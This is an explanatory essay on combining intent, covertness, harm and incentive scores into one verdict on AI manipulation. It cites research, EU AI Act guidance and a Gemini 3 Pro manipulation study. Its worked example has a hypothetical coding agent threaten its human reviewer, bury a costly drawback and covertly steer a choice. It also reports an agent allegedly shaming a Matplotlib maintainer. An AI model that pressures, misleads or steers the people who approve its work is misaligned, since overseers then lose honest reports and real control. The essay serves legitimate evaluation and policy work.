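# Combining intent, covertness, harm and incentive scores into one verdict on manipulation

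## The four axes and why a verdict needs a rule for combining them

Manipulation is influence that changes what a person believes, wants or does by bypassing their judgment. Researchers usually distinguish it from persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh, and from coercion, which removes the acceptable alternatives. The term was first applied to people, but researchers and lawmakers now also apply it to AI systems, including chatbots, recommender systems that choose the next video, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

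Most definitions of manipulation rest on several features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, and adds that it "often operates covertly". Because of the word "often", this description doesn't settle whether a message that exploits a weakness in full view of its target is manipulative. The same problem arises with every definition that lists features without specifying how many must be present, or how strongly.

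### The four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) groups the features used in earlier definitions into four axes: intent, covertness, harm and incentive. Each axis is a feature that an act of influence can have to a greater or lesser degree, so an assessor can score it, here from 0 to 1. All four are difficult to measure, but their meaning is clear enough to work with.

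A system has intent if an observer can understand it as going through "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". A shopping assistant that switches to warnings about low stock after flattery fails to produce a sale scores high, while one that produces a single such warning by chance scores low. The test concerns the system's behaviour and makes no claim about its inner life. It also leaves aside what the designers wanted, because Carroll and colleagues were interested in manipulation that no designer had planned.

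Covertness measures how little the person knows about the specific ways the system is trying to change them. A viewer may know that software picks the videos on a site without knowing that it picks them to shift the viewer's mood. Only knowledge of this second fact would lower the score. A covertness of 1 means that the person knows nothing of what the system is doing to them.

Harm is the extent to which the behaviour leaves people worse off. Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual test, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. A chatbot that talks someone into a loan they cannot repay scores high. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out scores low, because it greatly increases registrations, which many people welcome. But one could count bypassing a person's deliberation as a harm in itself,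 so the score depends partly on the assessor's values.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. Suppose a company trains a recommender to maximize watch time. The recommender has an incentive to start a user on a ten-part series that the user will feel compelled to finish, whatever the user gets out of it, because this raises watch time. It may never act on the incentive, because of limited data, too little training or chance. Incentive and intent therefore need separate scores, since a system can score high on incentive while behaving well.

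### A proposed definition and its withdrawal

In a version of the paper that circulated earlier in 2023, Carroll and colleagues proposed calling a system manipulative when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person or another agent, and when the influence is both intentional and covert. This amounts to a combining rule in which intent and covertness must both be present, harm plays no part, and the incentive need not be real. They left out harm because they thought any line between harmful and harmless changes of belief would be politically contentious. They included the words "as if" to cover cases such as an untrained recommender, still at its random starting settings, that happens to influence its users covertly and systematically even though no training process ever rewarded it for doing so.

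The early version describes a problem with the words "as if". For any behaviour x, there is an objective f with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y. A system that does x then acts as if it were pursuing f, so any influence on anybody counts as the pursuit of some incentive. As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggested allowing only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. They applied this to a lookup table, a program that only reads out stored responses. If the table covertly influences everyone who uses it, across many settings, a short objective such as keeping people engaged fits its behaviour, so the table counts as manipulative. If it influences one person in one setting and acts randomly elsewhere, the objective has to specify that setting and becomes about as complex as the behaviour itself, so they answered "No (likely)" to whether the table is manipulative.

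The version published in October 2023 keeps the four axes but does not fix how they combine. Its conclusion describes a "space of possible definitions" and leaves the choice to whoever needs a definition. By then, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) had adopted the earlier wording in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, their advice to European legislators, who were still amending the law. They proposed identifying "purposefully manipulative techniques" by incentive, intent and a high degree of covertness, but warned that a guilt trip can manipulate someone who sees exactly what is going on.

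### Who needs a single answer

A researcher who wants to describe a system can publish four scores and stop. A regulator cannot. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems, and a company that breaks the prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Either the company owes a fine or it does not. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions:

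- somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques aim at a material distortion of people's behaviour, or have that effect;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at the same time. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, repeats this for companies on its page *Prohibited practices*. The conditions differ from the four axes, and the Commission does not require intent, but both sets require combining several matters of degree into one answer. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the prohibition, notes that some of these matters are highly subjective.

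Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative text in its training data, which gives developers a reason to remove such text before training. A filter must either keep or drop each document, so the developer needs a single verdict even on a document that is covert but harmless.

An evaluator may also have to decide whether a model can be released. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks the company tracks. Google sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert assessments, to flag that a model may soon reach a critical capability level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model below that level counts as an acceptable risk. For a model that has reached it, external release depends on whether safeguards have reduced the remaining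 risk enough. Google is judging a whole model's capability rather than a single message, and it concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", but it still has to either release the model or withhold it.

Evaluators still need a rule when they have more measurements, because a model can score high on one and low on another. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how likely it is to succeed. An evaluator may therefore have to judge a model that uses such cues often but has little success. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on this work. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) gives each model even more scores, across five categories of scenario and fifteen manipulation strategies. These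 scores show which strategies a model relies on in which scenarios, but classifying the model as "manipulative" or "not manipulative" requires a rule, and choosing that rule is a separate decision from the scoring.

### One agent, four messages

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI coding agent to change its payment software, and a human reviewer must approve each change before it takes effect. The agent writes to the reviewer to ask for approval. Each message receives a profile, a list of four scores in the order intent, covertness, harm, incentive.

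In Message A (0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8), the agent openly pressures the reviewer to approve a harmful change. It wants to remove a security check that slows the software down, and it tells the reviewer that it will name them in the team channel as the cause of the delay unless they approve today.

Message B gets a middling score of 0.6 on all four axes. The agent gives a somewhat rosy summary of a change and puts a real drawback far down, where a hurried reviewer might miss it. The drawback will cost the company some money.

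In message C, the agent covertly steers the reviewer to a harmless choice between two software libraries that would do the job equally well. It orders and words the options so that the reviewer picks the one the agent favours and believes the choice was entirely their own. The message scores 0.9 for intent, 1.0 for covertness, 0.1 for harm and 0.4 for incentive.

Message D is an honest recommendation (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The change is sound, and the agent reports every test result, including the unfavorable ones, and recommends approval. The incentive score is high because training rewarded the agent for each approval it obtained.

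Message A resembles a real case. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down code from an AI agent. The agent then allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In a summary reproduced in Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Shambaugh called the post an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the changes. Such pressure is very public. One commenter on Schneier's post objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. That objection matters for assigning blame but not for scoring the agent's intent, because intent as Carroll and colleagues define it does not depend on what the operator wanted.

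The four profiles do not even give a ranking. One message is plainly worse than another only if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one, and no pair among the four meets that test. Message D, for example, is honest but has the highest incentive score, so none of the others is plainly worse than it.

### Four basic rules

A verdict is the single answer, manipulative or not, that a rule derives from a profile. The simplest rules start from a cut-off, the score at or above which an axis counts as met. With a cut-off of 0.5 on each axis, three of the four basic rules differ only in how many axes they require:

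- The all-of rule gives the verdict "manipulative" only if every axis meets its cut-off.
- The any-of rule gives it as soon as one axis does.
- The counting rule gives it if at least a fixed number of axes do, in this case three.

The fourth rule multiplies each score by a weight, adds the products to get a weighted score, and compares that with one cut-off. If all four weights are 1/4, the weighted score is the ordinary mean, for which the cut-off here is 0.55.

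| Message | Profile | Axes at 0.5 or above | Mean | All-of | Counting (three) | Mean (0.55) | Any-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B, middling | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 4 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C, hidden but harmless | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1, 0.4 | 2 | 0.60 | no | no | yes | yes |
| D, honest | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.325 | no | no | no | yes |

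With the same scores, one, two, three or four of the messages count as manipulative, depending on the rule. The all-of rule catches only B, which is probably not the message that would worry the company most, and clears the agent that threatens a reviewer to remove a security check. The any-of rule catches that agent but also flags D, and it would keep flagging nearly every recommendation the agent makes, however honest, because the training rewarded approvals.

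With the same cut-offs, the definition that Carroll and colleagues first proposed flags B and C and clears A and D, because it requires intent, covertness and at least an apparent incentive, but not harm. None of the four rules in the table flags exactly that pair.

Poverty researchers know this family of rules well, since a household can lack schooling, clean water and electricity in any combination. *Counting Approaches*, a text on that subject, describes one cut-off for each indicator and another for the number of indicators on which a household is deprived. It reports that poverty measures have mostly used the any-of rule or required an intermediate number of deprivations, and have rarely required all of them. The AI Act's prohibition takes this rarer form, requiring all its conditions to be met. One difference is that the prohibitions carry the highest fines, which is partly why the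 Commission wants them read narrowly.

In the table, each rule catches every message the previous rule caught and one more. Counting always catches every message that all-of catches, and any-of always catches every message that counting catches, because the three rules require four axes, three and one to meet their cut-offs. The mean has no fixed place in this order. A message with 0.5 on all four axes satisfies the all-of rule but falls below the required mean of 0.55, while a message with 1.0 on one axis and 0.45 on the others has a mean of about 0.59 but meets the cut-off on only one axis.

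### Compensation

The mean behaves differently because it lets a low score on one axis compensate for a high score on another, point for point. In D, three low scores outweigh an incentive score of 0.9, and the message passes. High scores can also outweigh a low one. A mean of 0.55 requires a total of 2.2, and C's scores for intent, covertness and incentive already add up to 2.3, so the rule would flag C even if its harm score were zero. B and C both have a mean of 0.60, so the mean alone cannot distinguish B, which is moderate on every axis, from C, which is a completely hidden push towards something harmless.

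Neither the all-of rule nor the any-of rule lets a score on one axis offset a score on another. Under the all-of rule, one low score is enough for a verdict of "not manipulative", however high the others are. The harm in A could rise to 1.0, with the agent pressing for a change that exposes every customer's card number, and the verdict would stay the same as long as the pressure remained open. The any-of rule judges D manipulative because of one high score, which no degree of openness or harmlessness can offset.

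Counting also allows compensation, but more coarsely. A message can miss the cut-off on one axis by any margin and still count as manipulative, so A's covertness score could drop from 0.2 to zero without changing the verdict. Exceeding a cut-off has no more effect than meeting it. C's covertness score of 1.0 counts the same as a 0.5 would, so C still passes on only two axes, one short of the three the rule requires.

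## Scoring each axis so that the scores can be combined

The verdicts in the table depend on the sixteen scores as much as on the rules. Those scores are invented, and a company with a real coding agent would have to produce its own. Researchers have proposed ways to measure each axis, but the results come in different forms, such as a yes-or-no answer, a share of people or a sum of money. A 0.6 for harm therefore may not mean the same thing as a 0.6 for covertness.

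### Incentive

Researchers usually analyse incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the decisions a system makes, the relevant facts about the world, and the utility that training maximizes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another path runs through the user's opinions. Because the recommender can gain clicks by changing opinions, it may have what the paper calls an "instrumental control incentive" over them. A diagram allows such an incentive for a variable exactly when a path leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

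In the coding agent's case, the message affects what the reviewer believes, the belief affects whether they approve, and approval raises the reward. This path exists whatever the message contains. It shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so an assessor who relied on the diagram alone would have to give all four messages the same incentive score, although the scores in their profiles range from 0.4 to 0.9.

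An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), is easier to turn into a graded score. It compares the best result the agent can achieve with the best it could achieve if it also controlled the variable directly. If the agent gets 60 approvals per 100 requests and could get 100 by setting the reviewer's beliefs at will, the gap is 40 approvals. But *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this definition overstates incentives because it includes events the agent cannot feasibly bring about. No message gives the agent full control over a reviewer's beliefs, so a more realistic score would use the rise in approvals that a given kind of message actually achieves.

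The weak point of either approach is the diagram. Carroll and colleagues note that it is often unclear which variables to include or how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. The result also depends on the period over which training counts reward. Flattering a reviewer for months to win their trust brings no reward if training scores each request separately, but it may if training rewards the total over a year.

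### Intent

Formal definitions of intent rely on a counterfactual. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) says, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes for which some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent if those outcomes were fixed at the values the chosen action would give them. The agent intends to affect every outcome in that set.

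If the reviewer in message A were certain to approve anyway, a polite request would serve the agent just as well as the threat, so the agent intended to affect the approval. If instead the team's morale were certain to suffer anyway, the agent would still have a reason to make the threat, so the damage to morale was a side effect.

Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on how the assessor models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The bystander counts as intending the collision but not the man's death if the model treats them as separate variables, but as intending the death if a single variable covers both. The result also depends on which alternatives the assessor includes. In another example, someone saves one person instead of two because saving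 two would ruin a pair of new shoes. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the rescuer counts as intending to save a life. If the assessor adds the option of saving two people, the rescuer also counts as intending to spare the shoes.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted differently;
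- it can observe or infer the result;
- it can foresee, by its own model of the world, that the action may cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

The last condition lets an assessor infer an aim from a choice, and Ashton defends this as what courts already do. But under this condition, the coding agent directly intended to win approval even with the honest message D, because it could have sent a vaguer message that was less likely to succeed. An assessor who wants to keep D's intent score at 0.2 has to ask whether the agent intended a narrower result, such as getting the reviewer to approve without weighing the evidence. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) also formalizes the legal idea that someone can intend the side effects of what they do. In law this covers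 side effects that are extremely likely, so the damage to morale in message A might count after all.

Both approaches require knowing what the agent predicts and prefers, which is hard to extract from a language model. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore propose a test based on behaviour. They also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which allows an agent to intend outcomes it does not believe it can influence. To apply the test, an evaluator changes the situation and checks whether the agent adapts. For example, a company could rerun message A's situation many times with approval guaranteed and count how often the agent drops the threat. An intent score of 0.9 would then mean it did so in nine out of ten reruns. But Ward and colleagues show that the test matches the agent's reasons only if the agent adapts optimally to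 every change, so an agent that kept making threats out of habit would appear to have no intent.

Such a score measures how consistently the agent adapts, which is different from how strongly it intends the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do define a quantity from 0 to 1, but it measures blameworthiness. They take the amount by which an action made an outcome more likely than an alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative was costlier:

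blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is the difference in probability, N sets how much costs matter, and the assessor uses the alternative that gives the highest result. If the threat raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.9, a polite request would have had a cost 2 higher, and N is 10, the result for that comparison is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This score can't replace an intent score, because a poisoner who is certain that someone else would otherwise have killed the victim has a blameworthiness of 0 despite intending to kill.

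Intent and incentive also overlap. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows intent exactly when it has a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. An assessor who derives both scores from one diagram counts the same fact twice, and with four equal weights that fact gets half the weight in the mean.

Observing behaviour helps separate the two. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can keep every viewer watching either by matching their taste for comedy or drama, or by showing addictive content. Both policies earn the full reward, so telling them apart requires a different test, such as replacing the viewer with one who is immune to addictive content. Only matching tastes would still work on that viewer.

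### Covertness

The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people what the system was doing to them. After message C, the company could ask several reviewers how the agent had tried to influence their choice of library. If none of them mentioned the order or the wording, the covertness score would be 1.0. For message A, a score of 0.2 would mean that one reviewer in five had missed the pressure.

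Carroll and colleagues warn that such answers can be wrong. People, including a system's designers, may misunderstand how it works. A direct question such as "Did the agent steer you?" also invites a yes, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests. The company could check for this by also asking about a tactic the agent did not use.

To measure covertness, Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a proxy, which could be tested, for example, by how well they predict its behaviour. But a reviewer can understand how the agent generally works and still miss what it did in a particular message. People can also be unaware of different things, such as how the system reaches decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues don't specify which of these should count, so two careful assessors could give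 the same message different scores.

### Harm

Scoring harm against what would otherwise have happened requires choosing a baseline. The easiest baseline is the person's state before the influence, but people also change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them. A reader who learns something from a news recommender has changed without being harmed. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss estimating how people would have changed without the system. For a recommender, "without the system" could mean showing posts at random, showing the newest first, using a competitor's recommender or having no platform at all. Each option can give a different harm score.

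Message B, with its buried and costly drawback, has the same problem. If the baseline is a complete summary that would have led the reviewer to reject the change, the whole loss counts as harm. If the baseline is a human colleague who would also have overlooked the drawback, the message made no difference and the harm score is 0. The message is the same in both cases, so the company needs to choose its baseline before it scores anything.

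### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues found in nine experiments that frequent manipulative cues do not reliably predict success. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with one experiment in each country on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. About a third then turned over cards with arguments slanted towards one side, while the others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

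In all of these conversations, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. For half of the participants who talked to it, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it no such cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and invest bonus money in the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask for advice and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

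The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- othering and maligning, which includes blaming an out-group;
- doubt about the person's environment, such as the news media or the people around them;
- doubt about the person's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

A language model judge marked the cues in the policy conversations, the only subject for which the researchers had validated the judge. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

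The outcomes differed much less. In the policy experiments, 175 of 1,193 participants donated after talking to the model when it had instructions to manipulate, and 174 of 1,192 donated when it had only a goal. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, three of the twelve comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference: the strengthening of existing beliefs in finance and in health, and changes of side in health.

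In the policy experiments, participants who talked with the model had higher odds of changing sides (the number who did divided by the number who did not) than participants given the cards. The odds were 2.10 times as high when the model was instructed to manipulate and 1.83 times as high when it had only a goal. In health, however, the model with only a goal strengthened the beliefs of 50% of the relevant participants, compared with 58% for the cards. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, so part of this result reflects the baseline.

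Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the conversations contained othering or doubt about the environment. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

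A single number would hide most of this. Suppose an evaluator averages the share of responses with cues and the share of participants who donated. The model with instructions to manipulate gets about 22.5, and the model with only a goal gets about 11.7. The first model looks almost twice as manipulative, although practically the same share of people donated in both cases. A third model that used cues in 5% of responses and persuaded 40% of people to donate would also get 22.5, but it would probably need quite different safeguards. Even a plain count of cues is hard to interpret, because it adds together cues associated with more belief change and cues associated with less.

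Akbulut and colleagues argue for keeping the measurements separate because they represent different harms. Trying to bypass someone's judgment wrongs that person even if the attempt fails, whereas harm from the outcome depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is against the person's interests. They prefer a profile of a model's manipulation to "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". A company that must allow or block a message can base its verdict on such a profile and keep the separate scores on record.

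Two features of the study make its numbers less certain. The outcome measures also count people who changed their minds because of good arguments, which may partly explain why the instructions to manipulate made so little difference. The judge's accuracy also fell from 0.948 on clear examples to 0.573 on a harder set, which the researchers built largely from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

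### Changing the scale can change the ranking

Averaging would cause trouble even with perfect measurements. An assessor may know that message A is more harmful than B, and B more harmful than C, without knowing whether the step from 0.6 to 0.9 is as large as the step from 0.3 to 0.6. Any other numbers in the same order would then express the assessor's judgment equally well. Squaring every harm score produces such numbers, because a larger score between 0 and 1 still has the larger square. The effect is easiest to see with harm and covertness alone:

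| Message | Harm | Covertness | Mean | Harm squared | Mean with harm squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.505 |
| B, middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

B ranks above A on the original scale but below A after squaring, although neither message has changed. On the original scale, a cut-off of 0.58 flags B but not A, but after squaring, any cut-off low enough to flag B also flags A.

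Squaring the harm scores also changes the verdict when all four axes are combined. B's mean falls from 0.60 to 0.54, just below the cut-off of 0.55, so B no longer counts as manipulative. C, which is almost harmless, stays above the cut-off at about 0.58.

Choices like this are common in practice. Suppose the company scores harm by financial loss, up to a maximum of €1 million. On a proportional scale, a loss of €1,000 scores 0.001. On a logarithmic scale that starts at €1, where each tenfold increase adds the same amount, it scores 0.5. Both scales rank losses in the same order, and a company could defend either, but they would give very different means.

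The all-of, any-of and counting rules do not have this problem, provided the cut-offs move with the scores. Squaring turns a harm cut-off of 0.5 into 0.25. A and B still meet it and C and D still miss it, so every verdict stays the same. The verdicts survive any change of scale that preserves the order, because these rules use only whether each score meets its cut-off. If the company squared the scores but left the cut-off at 0.5, B would miss it and the all-of rule would catch nothing.

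The company can correct for simpler changes in scoring. If it doubles all harm scores, it can halve the weight for harm, and if it adds a constant to them, it can raise the overall cut-off to match. But no weight or cut-off can undo a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so the company has to decide what equal steps on each axis mean before it chooses weights.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

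Even on a well-chosen scale, equal weights may not give the axes equal influence, because influence also depends on how the judge uses the scale. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge, often a language model, scores one by one. Developers average these scores into a single reward for training. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain Δ as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion, minus its average score for responses that do not. With K equally weighted criteria, meeting a criterion raises the expected reward by Δ/K, so a criterion with a larger gain has more influence.

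Suppose a judge of the coding agent's messages gives covert messages an average covertness score of 0.9 and open ones 0.1. Its harm scores are less extreme, averaging 0.6 for harmful messages and 0.4 for harmless ones. The gain is therefore 0.8 for covertness and 0.2 for harm. In a mean of four axes, being covert adds 0.2 to a message's expected score and being harmful adds 0.05, so covertness has four times the influence of harm even though the company gave them equal weights.

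The obvious correction, rescaling each criterion so that responses that miss it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1, usually made rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tested it. They rescaled the scores using the true labels, which a company would rarely have for new messages. They measured how often the total reward put a whole group of responses in the right order, with responses that met more criteria ranked higher. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on the dataset PointRubric, and from 14.87% to 12.39% on RubricHub-6. They also tried the correction on two transformed versions of the scores, and accuracy fell in three of four tests.

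The correction backfires partly because it magnifies errors. If the judge's harm scores typically differ from their average by 0.1, dividing by the gain of 0.2 turns this into an error of 0.5, while the same error in covertness becomes only 0.125. Harm, the criterion on which the judge was least decisive, therefore contributes the most noise.

Unequal gains help when the better response meets the large-gain criteria and hurt when the worse one does. On PointRubric, the original scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

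Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead. For each group of responses, their method splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two values to the nearer one, so no single score can dominate the total. The method raised the share of groups in the right order to 77.22% on PointRubric and 16.11% on RubricHub-6. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose from 84.89% to 85.37% on PointRubric and from 36.99% to 42.12% on RubricHub-6.

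They also tried reducing each score to "met" or "not met" and counting the criteria met, much as the counting rule does. With Mistral-7B, this put only 31.41% of the PointRubric groups in the right order, largely because many responses tied. Ties matter less to a company that wants a yes or no on each message than to a developer who needs a ranking. A bigger problem for the company is a judge that puts a score on the wrong side of the cut-off.

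## Requiring every condition to hold

The all-of rule treats all four axes as necessary for manipulation. A single convincing case of manipulation without covertness would show that covertness is not necessary, and the same goes for the other axes. Philosophers have been collecting such cases since the 1970s, mostly from dealings between people.

### Pressure in plain sight

Well-known defenders of covertness as a condition of manipulation include Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology. In 2019 they stated that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot examine or resist an influence they have not noticed. It also fits clear cases such as misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment).

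The usual counterexamples to requiring hidden influence are guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that these tactics are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Two philosophers propose requiring a hidden intention instead. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they can plausibly deny their intentions. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't hiding the intention to get one, and nagging does not seem to depend on deniability either.

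Neither proposal covers message A. The agent's aim is obvious, and it can hardly present the threat as a routine status report because it ties the threat to approval.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably requires covertness, but their reason is that other words already cover open influence. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. On this view, the agent in message A is coercing the reviewer. But the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues cite requires limiting someone's acceptable choices to one, and the reviewer can still refuse and put up with being named.

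Cases like this were among the first that philosophers discussed. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she would be upset if a patient refused a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. They class the doctor's behaviour as manipulation because refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

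A company can still require covertness and call message A something other than manipulation. It then needs a second rule against open pressure, or it will allow the threat.

### Influence that does no harm

Organ-donor defaults are a common counterexample to the claim that manipulation requires harm. Carroll and colleagues attribute their effect to inertia and to the mental effort of changing a default. The default therefore raises registrations without giving anyone a reason to register. If this is manipulation, it leaves few people worse off, so harm is not a necessary condition.

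One response is to deny that defaults manipulate. Some defenders of nudges (subtle changes in how a choice is presented) argue that every presentation pushes people in some direction, so choosing the direction deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make the rival late for a job interview. A donor form could also avoid a default by requiring everyone to tick yes or no.

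Another response is to count the loss of deliberation as a harm. Message C would then be harmful, but so would nearly every other covert message. The harm axis would mostly repeat the covertness axis, so requiring both would exclude few more messages than requiring covertness alone.

The harm condition is easier to defend as a limit on punishment than as part of what manipulation means. Someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner has still manipulated them, even if the friend benefits, and it would have been better to find another way to help. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. A lawmaker can accept this and still reserve fines for harmful cases. A company could also block only harmful messages while admitting that message C is manipulative.

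### Influence without a plan

According to Carroll and colleagues, Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. They only have to pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. Michael Klenk similarly describes manipulators as negligent, because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want.

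Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) discusses the example of automated website testing. An A/B test randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, and software can then adopt whichever version sells more. A designer who only wanted a "good" page may end up with one that exploits its visitors, although nobody planned this.

The example is a stronger objection to requiring human intent than to the intent axis, which concerns only the system's behaviour. The testing software selects pages by their effect on sales, so an assessor could give it a fairly high intent score while finding no bad intention in the designer.

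Other philosophers keep intent in the definition. Robert Noggle, for example, defines manipulative acts as intentional influence. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) regards his account as the most significant of its kind. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to require intent for AI systems. During training, a system may randomly try an action that happens to be covert, harmful and rewarded, and never repeat it. Without an intent condition, this accident would count as manipulation.

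Baron and Klenk can exclude some accidents because they still require an attempt to influence someone, but their accounts have other problems. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence others, which also describes a person who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop. Klenk's account makes message D harder to judge. The message is honest, but if the agent would have sent whatever won approval, honest or not, it was indifferent to the reviewer's reasons. The company could investigate this by giving the agent unsound changes and checking whether it still recommends them. That would measure the agent's general sensitivity to reasons, which cannot be judged from a single message.

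### Influence without an incentive

An untrained system could behave in a highly manipulative way by chance. Carroll and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, but they conclude from the possibility that incentives are not necessary for manipulation. Human cases support the same conclusion and are less far-fetched. Some definitions require the manipulator to benefit, but people also manipulate someone for that person's good and gain nothing themselves.

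Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives crucial for preventing manipulation, because they expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. Changing those incentives could stop a system from learning it. It therefore makes sense to look more closely at a system that has an incentive to manipulate, though the lack of one is a poor reason to clear a message.

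Of the four axes, incentive has the weakest claim to be necessary, followed by harm. Intent holds up fairly well if it includes carelessness, and covertness remains in dispute. Dropping a contested axis does not always change the verdicts on the coding agent's messages, however:

| Axes that must all reach 0.5 | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| All four | B |
| All except covertness | A, B |
| All except harm | B |
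| All except intent | B |
| All except incentive | B |
| Intent and covertness only | B, C |

Message A fails only on covertness, so its verdict depends on how the dispute about open pressure is resolved. Message C fails on both harm and incentive, so a company that wants to flag it has to drop both requirements.

### Definitions that list features

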